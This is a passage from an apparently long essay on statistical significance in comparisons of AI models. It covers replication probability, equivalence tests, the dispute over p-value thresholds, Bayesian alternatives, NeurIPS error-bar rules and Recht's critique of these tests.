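Low power makes a significant result less likely to reflect a repeatable effect, as the table of false results showed. Many researchers expect the opposite. *The worst of both worlds*, a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a widespread belief among psychologists that an effect found significant in a small sample will remain significant in a larger one. A significant result from a small study can even seem more impressive, as if the effect must be strong to show up in so little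 data. Hullman and colleagues consider a study "dead on arrival" if its standard error is large compared with any plausible effect.

Readers can best avoid overestimating a gain by knowing roughly how large an improvement is plausible. If earlier advances on a benchmark gained about half a point, and a new method gains 3 points on a few hundred questions, much of that gain is probably luck, even if it is statistically significant.

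### The chance that a repeat will also be significant

Suppose an experiment gives a z-score of exactly 1.96, and the observed lead equals the true one. If the analyst repeats the experiment with the same number of new questions, the new z-score is as likely to fall below 1.96 as above it, so the chance of a second significant result is about 50 percent. For A's z-score of 2.25, that chance is 61 percent.

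Goodman published this calculation in 1992 and argued from it that p-values overstate the evidence against the null hypothesis. Senn accepted the arithmetic and agreed that it was a useful warning to anyone planning to repeat a marginal result, but he thought the modest probability of getting a second p-value at least as small was "desirable". If a p-value of 0.05 practically guaranteed another at least as small, the two experiments combined would almost certainly give stronger evidence than the first alone, and a researcher could claim nearly all the benefit of the second experiment without running it.

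Senn also points out that the 50 percent depends on the size of the second experiment, which has nothing to do with what the first one found. By Senn's formulas, which start from a flat prior, a repeat of the same size after a z-score of 1.96 has a 50 percent chance of being significant in the same direction, but a repeat with four times as many questions has an 81 percent chance. A same-size repeat has a 92 percent chance of favouring the same model, whether or not the difference is significant. A failure to repeat significance is therefore weak evidence that the first result was wrong, and a long series of experiments of which half were significant would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

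Mayo, who reprinted parts of Senn's letter in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025), argues that such complaints rest on concepts foreign to significance tests. Neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson offered the p-value as a forecast of the next experiment. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help a developer who needs such a forecast. The 50 percent figure is also too high for published results, because a lead that became known because it was significant is probably exaggerated. If the true lead is only one standard error, a repeat experiment of the same size will be significant about 17 percent of the time.

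### "Better on benchmark X but not on benchmark Y"

A common mistake is to conclude that one effect is larger than another because only the first is significant, without testing the difference between them. *Problems with the concept of statistical significance* gives a standard example with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so its z-score is only 1.1, which is not significant under the two-standard-error rule.

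The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern wrote the best-known paper, published in 2006, on the mistake of assuming that two results differ significantly because one is significant and the other is not. Their abstract, reproduced in *The significance of significance testing* (2012), distinguishes this mistake from the familiar complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. P-values of 0.048 and 0.052 obviously hardly differ, but Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* shows that even 0.005 and 0.2 can easily come from two runs of the same experiment. Their z-scores, 2.81 and 1.28, are only 1.1 standard errors apart. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* reports that a huge proportion of neuroscience papers make this mistake.

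A significant result and a nonsignificant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other. Machine-learning researchers often overlook this when they write "our method beats the baseline on benchmark X but not on benchmark Y". Suppose the method leads by 4 points on X and by 2 points on Y, each with a standard error of 1.78. The z-scores are 2.25 and 1.12, so only the lead on X is significant. But the two leads differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is no evidence that the method suits X better than Y. Averaging the leads gives 3 points with a standard error of 1.26 and a z-score of 2.38, so including the result on Y slightly strengthens the overall evidence for the method.

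Miller's invented comparison of Galleon and Dreadnought contains a related mistake. Because only Galleon's lead on MATH was significant, Miller treats Dreadnought's leads on HumanEval and MGSM as indistinguishable from noise and suggests that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon overall. But Dreadnought's average lead on those two benchmarks is 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.35 (z = 2.1). Someone could object that the two were chosen because they agree, so it is more informative to compare results between benchmarks. Galleon's margin over Dreadnought is 5.6 points higher on MATH than on HumanEval, a difference of 2.5 standard errors, and 2.8 standard errors higher on MATH than on MGSM, which suggests that the two models have different strengths.

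A reader could make the same mistake with results from the forecasting site Metaculus, which compares a team of AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the gap for each season. The professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, which was significant, and by 8.9 points in the fourth quarter, which was not. The programs had not measurably caught up, because the 2.4-point change has a standard error of about 7. The lead dropped from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026. That drop is about 3.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real change.

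### Significant but too small to matter

With enough questions, almost any true difference becomes significant. Card and colleagues' figures imply that a gap of about 0.08 percentage points would be significant on QQP, which has 390,965 questions. For a user, that gap means about one extra correct answer in every 1,250 questions.

Whether a difference of 0.08 points matters depends on the use. For a company that handles a billion requests a day, it means 800,000 more correct answers daily, but for most others, a difference in price or speed would easily outweigh it. A company that would switch models only for a gain of at least 1 point should check whether the whole confidence interval is above 1 point, rather than whether it excludes zero.

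Bias can also easily produce very small gaps. A gap of 0.08 points could come from a slightly better prompt for one model, or from training that model on about 1 percent of QQP's test questions. The standard error is so small that either gap would look certain.

### When a non-significant gap is read as a tie

The opposite mistake is to treat two models as equal because their difference is not significant. On a small enough benchmark, the difference between almost any two models would not be significant.

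In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains parity as being "statistically indistinguishable". By that definition, a benchmark with fewer questions would have shown parity sooner.

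Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make real differences even harder to detect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, after a correction for 527 tests, none of the forecasters tested on ForecastBench beat the market prices they had been given. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests requires a z-score of 3.9. A forecaster whose true advantage was 2.8 standard errors, enough for 80 percent power in a single test, would reach 3.9 only 14 percent of the time. A null result after such a correction is therefore weak evidence that no forecaster can beat the market.

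Wilson gives the professionals' 0.26-point lead a two-sided p-value of 0.935 and concludes, more carefully, that the sample is not enough to confirm they were ahead. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from a 6-point lead for the programs to a 6.5-point lead for the professionals. On this scale, a 6-point lead means that a team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 6 percent higher, for example 64 percent instead of 60. The result rules out a lead as large as the 20 points of 2025, but it does not show a tie, because either side could still have had a modest advantage.

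An analyst needs an equivalence test to support a claim that two models are equal. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the margin. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, one to reject a lead that large for A and the other to reject one for B. Both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

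Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. With a margin of 1 point:

| Observed lead | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.78 | 1.1 to 6.9 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.3 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | −2.4 to 3.4 | No | No |

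Many published "ties" belong in the last row, where there are too few data to show either a difference or equivalence. For Metaculus's summer result, the 90 percent interval is about −5.0 to 5.5 points. The two teams would count as equivalent if Metaculus had set a margin of 6 points in advance, but not if it had set one of 3.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes at least as much data as showing that they differ. If two models that score near 80 percent are equally good, a test needs about 3,400 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other, and about 13,700 to have the same chance of showing that they are within 1 point. On the 500-question benchmark, even two models with identical scores would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin unless they agreed on far more questions than A and B do.

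## The dispute over significance thresholds

When researchers care mainly about which side of a threshold a result falls on, they are more likely to report exaggerated gains, declare ties where real differences exist, and treat trivial differences as important. Statisticians have criticised this habit for decades. Since 2016 they have argued over whether to move the threshold, justify it case by case or drop it.

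### Three statements in five years

In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued its first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), trace it partly to the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach p = 0.05 because scientists and journals use it, and that people use it because colleges taught it. They admit that the statement's six principles were not new. One is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a business decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Another is that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

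Three years later, the editorial *Moving to a World Beyond “p < 0.05”* (Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar, 2019) went further and advised researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". It still recommended reporting exact p-values, such as 0.08, but advised against sorting results into categories by p-value, by whether an interval includes zero, or by any other statistic. More than 800 researchers signed a similar call in *Nature*, according to Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019). Of the 43 papers the editorial introduced, Mayo counted only five or six that endorsed abandoning significance.

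Wasserstein was the executive director of the American Statistical Association, so readers could easily mistake the editorial for official policy. The association's president appointed a task force to deal with the confusion. The task force called p-values and significance tests "important tools that should not be abandoned" in its *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021). Mayo welcomed the task force in *Statisticians Rise Up To Defend (error statistical) Hypothesis Testing* (2021), but regretted that the association had needed one to explain that its director had not spoken for it.

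The task force's members considered thresholds helpful "when actions are required". They did not defend 5 percent as a threshold for everything, and wanted people to set thresholds according to a study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Abandon, lower, justify or keep

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Abandon Statistical Significance* that biomedicine and the social sciences wrongly require a result to reach p < 0.05 before anyone considers earlier evidence, the quality of the data, the plausibility of the mechanism, or costs and benefits. They would keep the p-value as a continuous measure with no priority over these other factors. They would accept a paper whose main result had a p-value of 0.2 if the question mattered and the interpretation was accurate.

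Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed in the same year to keep the gate but move it to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, which is about 2.8 standard errors. Part of their case rests on the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under an alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null. In one version, the alternative is that the true difference is either +m or −m standard errors, with equal probability, where m gives a 5 percent test 75 percent power. That makes m equal to 2.63. For an observed z-score of z:

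Bayes factor ≈ ½ × e^(mz − m²/2)

A z-score of 1.96 gives a Bayes factor of only 2.7, and a z-score of 2.81 gives about 25.

Mayo's *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) objects that this begs the question, because people who justify tests by their error rates have no reason to accept a Bayes factor as the measure of a good threshold, even if they want a lower one. The figure also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the analyst assumes that any difference must be an improvement, the ½ disappears, and a z-score of 2.54 is enough for a Bayes factor of 25.

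Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, reject any universal significance threshold (alpha). They want researchers to choose one for each study and justify it before collecting data, and they too would drop the label "statistically significant". Suppose a company thinks Model A's true lead over Model B is equally likely to be 0 or 3 points, and will measure it with a standard error of 1.5 points. If switching to A for no gain is as bad as missing a 3-point gain, the best threshold is a measured lead of 1.5 points, or one standard error. It rises to two standard errors only if a useless switch is about seven times as bad as a missed gain.

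Mayo, who co-wrote *Justify your alpha*, defends significance tests because they control error rates. In *Statistical significance and its critics*, Mayo and Hand (2022) blame most of the trouble on misunderstanding and misuse, and warn that the proposed remedies could damage science. *P-Value Thresholds*, Mayo's reply to the 2019 editorial, complains that reformers are making tests a scapegoat.

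These positions lead to different reports of A's 4-point lead on the 500-question benchmark, which had a z-score of 2.25 and a p-value of 0.025:

| Position | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| Abandon the threshold | A lead of 4 points, an interval of 0.5 to 7.5, the p-value, and whatever else is known about the models |
| Lower it to 0.005 | A suggestive result that needs more data |
| Justify it | A verdict that depends on the threshold the analyst defended beforehand |
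| Keep tests as error control | Evidence of a real difference at the 5 percent level, if the analyst planned the comparison in advance |

### Is the true difference ever exactly zero?

McShane and colleagues consider a true effect of exactly zero implausible in the fields they discuss, where effects vary from person to person and every experiment has some systematic error. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) makes the same argument about machine learning. No two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so anyone with enough data can reject the null hypothesis.

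Mayo answered this objection in the comments on Gelman's 2024 guest post, *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. In Mayo's view, a null hypothesis is only the claim that chance variation can explain what the researcher saw, and often nobody knows whether that claim is false. The physicists who found the Higgs boson did not know beforehand that there was a signal, and many promising bumps in their data disappear. Gelman accepted that significance tests may suit particle physics, and agreed that the title of "Abandon Statistical Significance" could have been limited to the biomedical and social sciences.

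Gelman's argument applies to most model comparisons, but a true difference of exactly zero is a serious possibility in a few cases. For example, a leaderboard may list one model under two names, or an engineer may need to check that new server software has left a model's answers unchanged.

A test can still be useful when the null hypothesis is certainly false, because it can show which model is better. If model A's true lead over model B is positive but tiny, B comes out significantly ahead in just under 2.5 percent of experiments, and less often if A's lead is larger. The two-standard-error rule therefore limits the chance of naming the wrong model to about 2.5 percent, and a non-significant result does not establish which model is better. An analyst who could tolerate a 5 percent chance of error would need only 1.645 standard errors.

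Gelman finds rejecting the null hypothesis unhelpful, since it was false anyway, but treats non-rejection as a sign that there are too few data. Mayo replies that if the test would very probably have detected a meaningful effect, a non-significant result is also evidence that any effect is smaller than that. Both are right, depending on the size of the benchmark. A non-significant result on 500 questions is uninformative about a 1-point lead, but on 20,000 questions it would be good evidence against one.

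### Does a stricter threshold only move the problem?

Lakens and colleagues point out that keeping 80 percent power takes about 70 percent more data at a threshold of 0.005 than at 0.05. For two models that score near 80 percent, detecting a true 1-point lead would take about 21,400 questions instead of 12,600.

Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces the tests' power if the benchmark stays the same size. The laboratory that tried 1,000 changes, of which 100 helped, had tests with 50 percent power, and 47 percent of its significant results were false at the usual threshold. At 0.005, about 20 real improvements and four or five useless changes would be significant, if the real improvements are all the same size. The false share would fall to about 18 percent, but the laboratory would miss 80 real improvements instead of 50. The real improvements that reached significance would also be more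 exaggerated, measuring 1.7 times their true size on average instead of 1.4. McShane and colleagues had warned of this, and said that they could not tell whether the lower threshold would do more good than harm.

They also found an oddity in applying the stricter threshold only to new effects. Suppose one study has a p-value of 0.003 and another has 0.03. If the study with 0.003 came first, it is a discovery and the other study confirms it. If the study with 0.03 came first, there was no discovery to confirm, even though the evidence is the same.

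Supporters of the 0.005 threshold cite a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 49 percent were significant again, compared with 24 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues calculate that the difference between these two rates has a p-value of 0.015, so under the proposed rule it is only suggestive. They add that some of the weaker results probably came from researchers who adjusted their analyses until they reached 0.05, and such researchers could aim for 0.005 instead.

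Language-processing researchers had a similar proposal before psychologists did. Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014), in *What’s in a p-value in NLP?*, recommended a cut-off of 0.0025, or about three standard errors. If R is the number of real improvements that researchers test for every useless change, then:

share of significant findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + threshold)

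They assumed 50 percent power and an R of 0.1, meaning one real effect for every ten null effects tested. Under those assumptions, half of the significant findings are true at a threshold of 0.05, and about 95 percent (0.05 / 0.0525) are true at 0.0025.

The arithmetic is correct, but the cut-off depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Real improvements per useless change | Power | Threshold that keeps false findings at 5% | In standard errors |
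|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 10 | 80% | 0.0042 | 2.9 |
| 1 to 10 | 50% | 0.0026 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 100 | 50% | 0.00026 | 3.7 |

The two-standard-error rule is about right for a field in which half of the ideas work and the tests are powerful. Søgaard and colleagues assumed one real improvement for every ten useless changes, because researchers who needed more than seven attempts per significant result "would never get to write papers". But that ratio gives seven attempts only if the tests never miss a real improvement. With 50 percent power, it gives about 11. At that power, one significant result in seven attempts would imply roughly one real improvement for every four useless changes, and a significance cut-off near 0.007.

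The formula also keeps power at 50 percent as the threshold gets stricter, but that would take about 2.4 times as much test data. With the same data, power would drop to 14 percent, and about 15 percent of significant findings would be false.

Søgaard and colleagues stress that their stricter cut-off of 0.0025 assumes unbiased data and a perfect measure of quality. In their own experiments, they compared two programs that label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. By the standard measure, the programs differed significantly on three of ten data sets, and on one of those three, the program that usually did worse did better. A researcher free to choose among three measures could find a significant difference on eight. (The paper gives nine, but its list of p-values supports eight.) Six of those eight differences would still be significant at the stricter cut-off, so it does little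 to stop a researcher from getting a significant result by choosing the measure afterwards.

### Would claims become looser without a threshold?

Defenders of thresholds often argue that they restrain reviewers' biases and researchers' enthusiasm. McShane and colleagues answer that the p-value is less objective than it looks, because different reasonable analyses of the same data give different values. For example, when one model beat another on five of 20 questions and lost on none, the standard tests gave p-values from 0.010 to 0.0625. McShane and colleagues also point out that journals already weigh novelty and importance without a numerical cut-off.

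Mayo thinks nobody can do without a threshold. No one should present an effect as good evidence against chance if chance alone would produce a larger one more than half the time, and anyone who agrees has accepted a threshold of 50 percent. Even calling a result "inconclusive", as Gelman does, requires some standard. Gelman concedes part of this and admits to a tension, because checking a statistical model against data involves asking whether the mismatch is more than chance would produce, which resembles a significance test.

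Mayo's example shows that researchers need some standard, but not that their conclusion should change between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051. A threshold also restrains only researchers who fixed their analysis in advance, as the word-labelling example shows. But without a threshold, a researcher could call a p-value of 0.15 "encouraging" for a favoured method and "inconclusive" for a rival, and reviewers would have no agreed rule to cite.

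### A threshold that depends on costs

Gelman's guest post answered Lakens, who had argued that any yes-or-no decision ultimately relies on some critical value, which can be converted into a p-value. Gelman's counterexample is a company that can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before testing it, the company's beliefs about the benefit follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $100,000. The company then runs an experiment that estimates the benefit with standard error s.

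The company should combine the estimate with its earlier beliefs. Writing C for the cost and σ for the standard deviation of those beliefs, the expected benefit is:

estimate × σ² / (σ² + s²)

The company gains on average if this exceeds C, so it should adopt the innovation if:

estimate > C × (1 + s²/σ²)

Gelman works out the last two rows of this table, and the same formula gives the others:

| Standard error of the estimate | Adopt if the estimate exceeds | In standard errors |
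|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,001 | 10.0 |
| $5,000 | $10,025 | 2.0 |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | 1.0 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 0.2 |

No fixed multiple of the standard error fits all four rows. Under the two-standard-error rule, the company would adopt an innovation with an estimated benefit of $3,000 and a standard error of $1,000, even though that benefit doesn't cover the cost. It would reject one with an estimated benefit of $150,000 and a standard error of $100,000. If the company had no earlier beliefs (an infinite σ), it should adopt any innovation whose estimated benefit exceeds its cost, whatever the standard error.

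Gelman does find a case that leads to a fixed threshold, in which the company has no prior beliefs and cares only whether the benefit is positive, not how large it is. The company should then adopt when the probability of a positive benefit exceeds L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ is the loss from a wrong adoption and L₂ is the loss from a wrong refusal. A cut-off of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to a probability of 97.5 percent, so it is right when a wrong adoption is 39 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Gelman calls this a weird way to value outcomes because it counts a gain of a billion dollars the same as a gain of 50 cents.

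The same method can guide a choice between a cheap model and an expensive one. Suppose a company sends Model B a million requests a year and each extra correct answer is worth 50 cents, so one point of accuracy is worth $5,000 a year. The 500-question benchmark resembles the company's requests and gives a standard error of 1.78 points. Before the test, the company expects gaps between such models to average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

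| Extra yearly cost of Model A | True lead that pays for it | Lead A needs on the benchmark | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 points | above 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 1 point | 1.4 points | 0.8 |
| $10,000 | 2 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 |
| $20,000 | 4 points | 5.4 points | 3.0 |

If the prices are equal and switching is free, the company should take the model with the higher score, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Model A's observed lead of 4 points justifies paying an extra $10,000 a year but not $20,000, although its statistical significance is the same at either price.

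At $10,000, there is still a 27 percent chance that A's true lead is too small to cover the cost. Knowing the true lead exactly would be worth about $1,200 a year on average, so the company should pay for more testing only if it costs less than that.

The weakness of this approach is that the required lead depends on the company's earlier beliefs. If the company had expected gaps with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3, A would need a lead of 8.3 points to justify the $10,000. If it had expected expensive models to be 2 points better on average, a lead of 2 points would be enough. Gelman acknowledges that Bayesian decision analysis has many settings that a researcher can get wrong or manipulate, and that a standard method makes results easier to compare.

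A company can choose its own assumptions, but a benchmark's publisher cannot know every reader's costs. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the publisher reports the lead and its standard error, but not if it reports only that the lead is "significant".

### Probabilities instead of p-values

Benavoli and colleagues want researchers who compare classifiers to replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. Their main argument is that researchers want to know the probability that one method is better, and a p-value is not that probability. They define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, which they set at 1 percentage point either way. They calculate three probabilities: that the first classifier is better by more than 1 point, that the two are within 1 point, and that the second is better by more than 1 point.

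Their main example compares naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with AODE, a more elaborate variant. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each of 54 data sets, giving 100 accuracy differences per data set. Because the training sets overlap, they used Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the standard error. With the prior they chose, the posterior distribution of the true difference has the same shape as the t distribution used in the corrected test, but is centred on the observed difference.

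On a data set about squash that had not been stored, AODE was on average 5.6 points more accurate than naive Bayes, with a p-value of 0.304. A significance test shows only that this difference is not significant. The Bayesian analysis gives a 78.8 percent probability that AODE is better by more than 1 point, 12.6 percent that naive Bayes is, and 8.6 percent that the two are practically equivalent. On a hepatitis data set, the difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.048, but it was only 0.2 points. In the Bayesian analysis, practically all of the probability was on a difference of no more than 1 point, so the two classifiers were practically equivalent.

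Benavoli and colleagues reach a verdict when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95 percent. This follows from treating a wrong verdict as 20 times as costly as no verdict, because a 5 percent chance of losing 20 equals a certain loss of 1. They applied the rule to every pair among five classifiers, or 540 comparisons in all:

| Significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No verdict |
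|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian rule produced 222 verdicts, compared with 199 for the significance test, but confirmed only 71 percent of the differences the test had found significant. However, 40 of the 74 new findings of equivalence came from comparing one decision-tree program with a slightly modified version of itself.

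Much of the improvement comes from the region of practical equivalence rather than from the Bayesian calculation, because an equivalence test with a 1-point margin would also find the two classifiers equivalent on the hepatitis data. The 95 percent rule is still a threshold, and Benavoli and colleagues admit that automatic verdicts bring back some of the black-and-white thinking they criticise.

The choice of prior can also determine whether there is a verdict. With a flat prior, A's 4-point lead over B gives a 95.4 percent probability that A is better by more than 1 point, which is just enough for a verdict. With a prior based on the company's expectation of gaps around 3 points, the probability is 90 percent, which is too low.

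Mayo's deeper objection concerns selective reporting. Benavoli and colleagues count it as an advantage that their probabilities do not depend on the researcher's intentions, such as when to stop collecting data. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which only the observed data matter, not what else the researcher might have done or reported. Mayo considers this a serious fault because error rates depend on those things. Suppose a developer tests 20 useless changes and reports only the best. The z-score of that change will average about 1.87, and at that value a flat prior gives roughly a 97 percent probability that the change helps.

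An ordinary p-value for that one change would be just as misleading, which is why the 2016 statement calls for full disclosure. Given all 20 results, a significance tester can correct for 20 comparisons, and a Bayesian can fit a multilevel model of the kind McShane and colleagues recommend. Such a model would estimate that the changes' true effects hardly differ, and would shrink its estimate for the best one almost to zero. Neither correction is possible if the developer keeps the other 19 results private.

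## Whether machine learning needs significance tests

Statisticians disagree about where to set the significance threshold, or whether to have one. Machine-learning researchers also disagree about whether a paper should have to report error bars at all.

### What NeurIPS asks of authors

The NeurIPS conference introduced its paper checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The first version, NeurIPS's *Checklist*, had one question about statistics, which was whether authors had reported error bars, for example over repeated runs with different random seeds. In 2022 NeurIPS kept that question and explained that authors could also answer "yes" if they reported confidence intervals or significance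 tests.

In 2023 the question grew to include other information about statistical significance. NeurIPS added a paragraph of instructions in 2024 and repeats them in its 2026 template. Under these instructions, authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard error ("1-sigma") are acceptable if labeled. Authors who have not checked that their errors are normally distributed should preferably report a "2-sigma error bar" rather than claim a "96% CI".

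That last piece of advice is clumsy but basically sensible. "Two standard errors" describes a calculation, whereas stating a percentage for coverage relies on the normal curve. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 75 percent of estimates fall within two true standard errors of their mean. Even for normal errors, the figure of 96 percent is slightly wrong, because two standard errors cover 95.4 percent.

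Error bars are still optional at NeurIPS. The conference rejects papers that leave out its checklist, but an author may answer "no" to the question about error bars, for instance because repeated runs would take too much compute.

### What papers and laboratories report

Of the 445 language-model benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately across the review's questions. It covers papers published up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the newer NeurIPS instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the figure and rightly cautions that it doesn't mean every reported difference is noise.

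Some differences are too large to need a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent. Even if each score has a standard error of 4.5 points, the largest Anthropic gives, the gap of 23.6 points is 3.7 times its own standard error.

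Other differences in the same document are tiny. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 programming problems, Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 89.5 percent to 89.1, or about one problem. The document's summary table prints the best score in each row in bold and has no error bars. The trade publication R&D World (2026) compared five models using Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, and it also gives scores to a tenth of a point without standard errors. Anthropic does put 95 percent intervals on some of its charts of the model's behaviour.

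The text of the system card gives standard errors for two benchmarks, and they seem to measure different things. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent over ten attempts per task, and three other models made fifteen attempts per task. Anthropic puts every model's standard error at 1.6 to 2 points. The formula for independent answers gives almost exactly that:

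√(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) = 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, and about 1.6 for the others

Anthropic therefore appears to have treated 660 attempts at 66 tasks as 660 separate tasks. If half of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, as in Wang's model, the standard error for command-line work in general would be about 4.5 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with similar numbers of attempts, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and says that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. A reader who took the figures for both benchmarks at face value would think the first was much more precise than it probably is.

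### Why one-standard-error bars invite overconfidence

An error bar of one standard error does not contain the true value about one time in three, even when everything about it is correct. If the standard error is estimated from only three training runs, this happens 42 percent of the time.

Comparing two such bars is also risky, as the 500-question example showed. If two equally good models have independent and equally precise scores, their bars fail to overlap in 16 percent of experiments.

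On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Opus 5 scored 52.3 percent. Bars of one standard error would run from 54.2 to 57.4 and from 50.7 to 53.9, so they would not overlap. But the unpaired formula gives a z-score of 1.56, which is below the rule's threshold of two, and a p-value of about 12 percent. A paired analysis could give a different result.

Unlabelled bars are worse. Suppose that two methods differ by 2 points after five training runs each, and both averages carry the label "± 1":

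| What "± 1" means | Standard error of each average | z-score of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the runs | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Standard error | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.36 | 3.9 |

With so few runs, the correct multiplier is 2.31, so the gap is significant under two of the readings but not the third. NeurIPS's labelling rules are tedious, but they resolve this ambiguity.

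### Recht's case against the tests

Benjamin Recht thinks the rules address the wrong problem. He had little objection to the 2021 question, since it is worth knowing when a result varies widely between seeds, but he objected to what followed and called statistics a set of arbitrary rules for getting approval.

Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, criticizes what he loosely calls classical inferential statistics, which includes significance tests and error bars. His first argument is that researchers built machine learning largely without these tools and would have built nothing if they had followed them. Larger networks and attention mechanisms (which let a language model relate each word to others) came from engineers' intuition. Even the habit of testing on held-out data came from practice, and Recht thinks statistical theory still cannot explain why it works so well. His best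 evidence for this is the rebuilt image benchmarks, on which models kept nearly the same order.

Recht's second argument is that readers can check a claim directly. He endorses a blog commenter's description of machine-learning papers as advertisements for "pull requests", which are proposed changes to shared code. Anyone can run the new code and decide whether to keep it, so nobody needs 90 pages of robustness checks. The argument builds on *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which credits recent AI progress to "frictionless reproducibility", meaning shared data, shared code and open competitions that are all easy to use.

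The same commenter made the third argument, that systematic errors are usually larger than sampling errors. A systematic error pushes a score the same way every time, so repeating the test does not average it out. Giving precise figures for the sampling error then looks rigorous but leaves out most of the uncertainty. He had tried several of the top models from a coding leaderboard and found that their ranks did not match his experience, because his programming language, tools and prompts were different from the leaderboard's.

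Finally, Recht sees no use for error bars on very small benchmarks. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 questions, and it is interesting if a machine can solve even one. With so few questions, a researcher can read the answers.

Recht wants to replace the tests with stronger norms for sharing code, data and models openly. NeurIPS asks authors to disclose the assumptions behind their error bars but does not require them to release code. Recht blames the lack of a code requirement on the influence of companies at the large conferences.

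### How good are these arguments?

The lack of a control group weakens Recht's historical argument. He mocked NeurIPS for the same flaw when it called its checklist an experiment. Machine learning progressed without routine significance tests, but it might have progressed faster or slower with them. Many of its advances were also large or were repeated many times by other teams, so they hardly needed a test, unlike a method that gains half a point on one benchmark.

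On small benchmarks, Recht is right about claims such as "A machine can solve a problem like this," which need one genuine solution and no standard error, provided the solution had not leaked into the training data. His point doesn't extend to "Model A is better than Model B." Suppose A solves 9 of the 15 questions and B solves 7, with A alone right on four and B alone right on two. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.69. Reading the answers may reveal why each model failed, which a p-value can't show, but six disagreements are still too few to be good evidence of which model would do better on the next 15 questions.

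In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, Jessica Hullman (2025) asked why some researchers dismiss efforts to report uncertainty more thoroughly. Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on Gelman's blog, does not think significance testing is the answer either. She complained that critics of the NeurIPS checklist offered no other way to bring claims into line with evidence, so they seemed to be saying that uncertainty could stay an afterthought. Recht replied that openness was his alternative. Hullman later objected that he had made her post look like a defence of the checklist.

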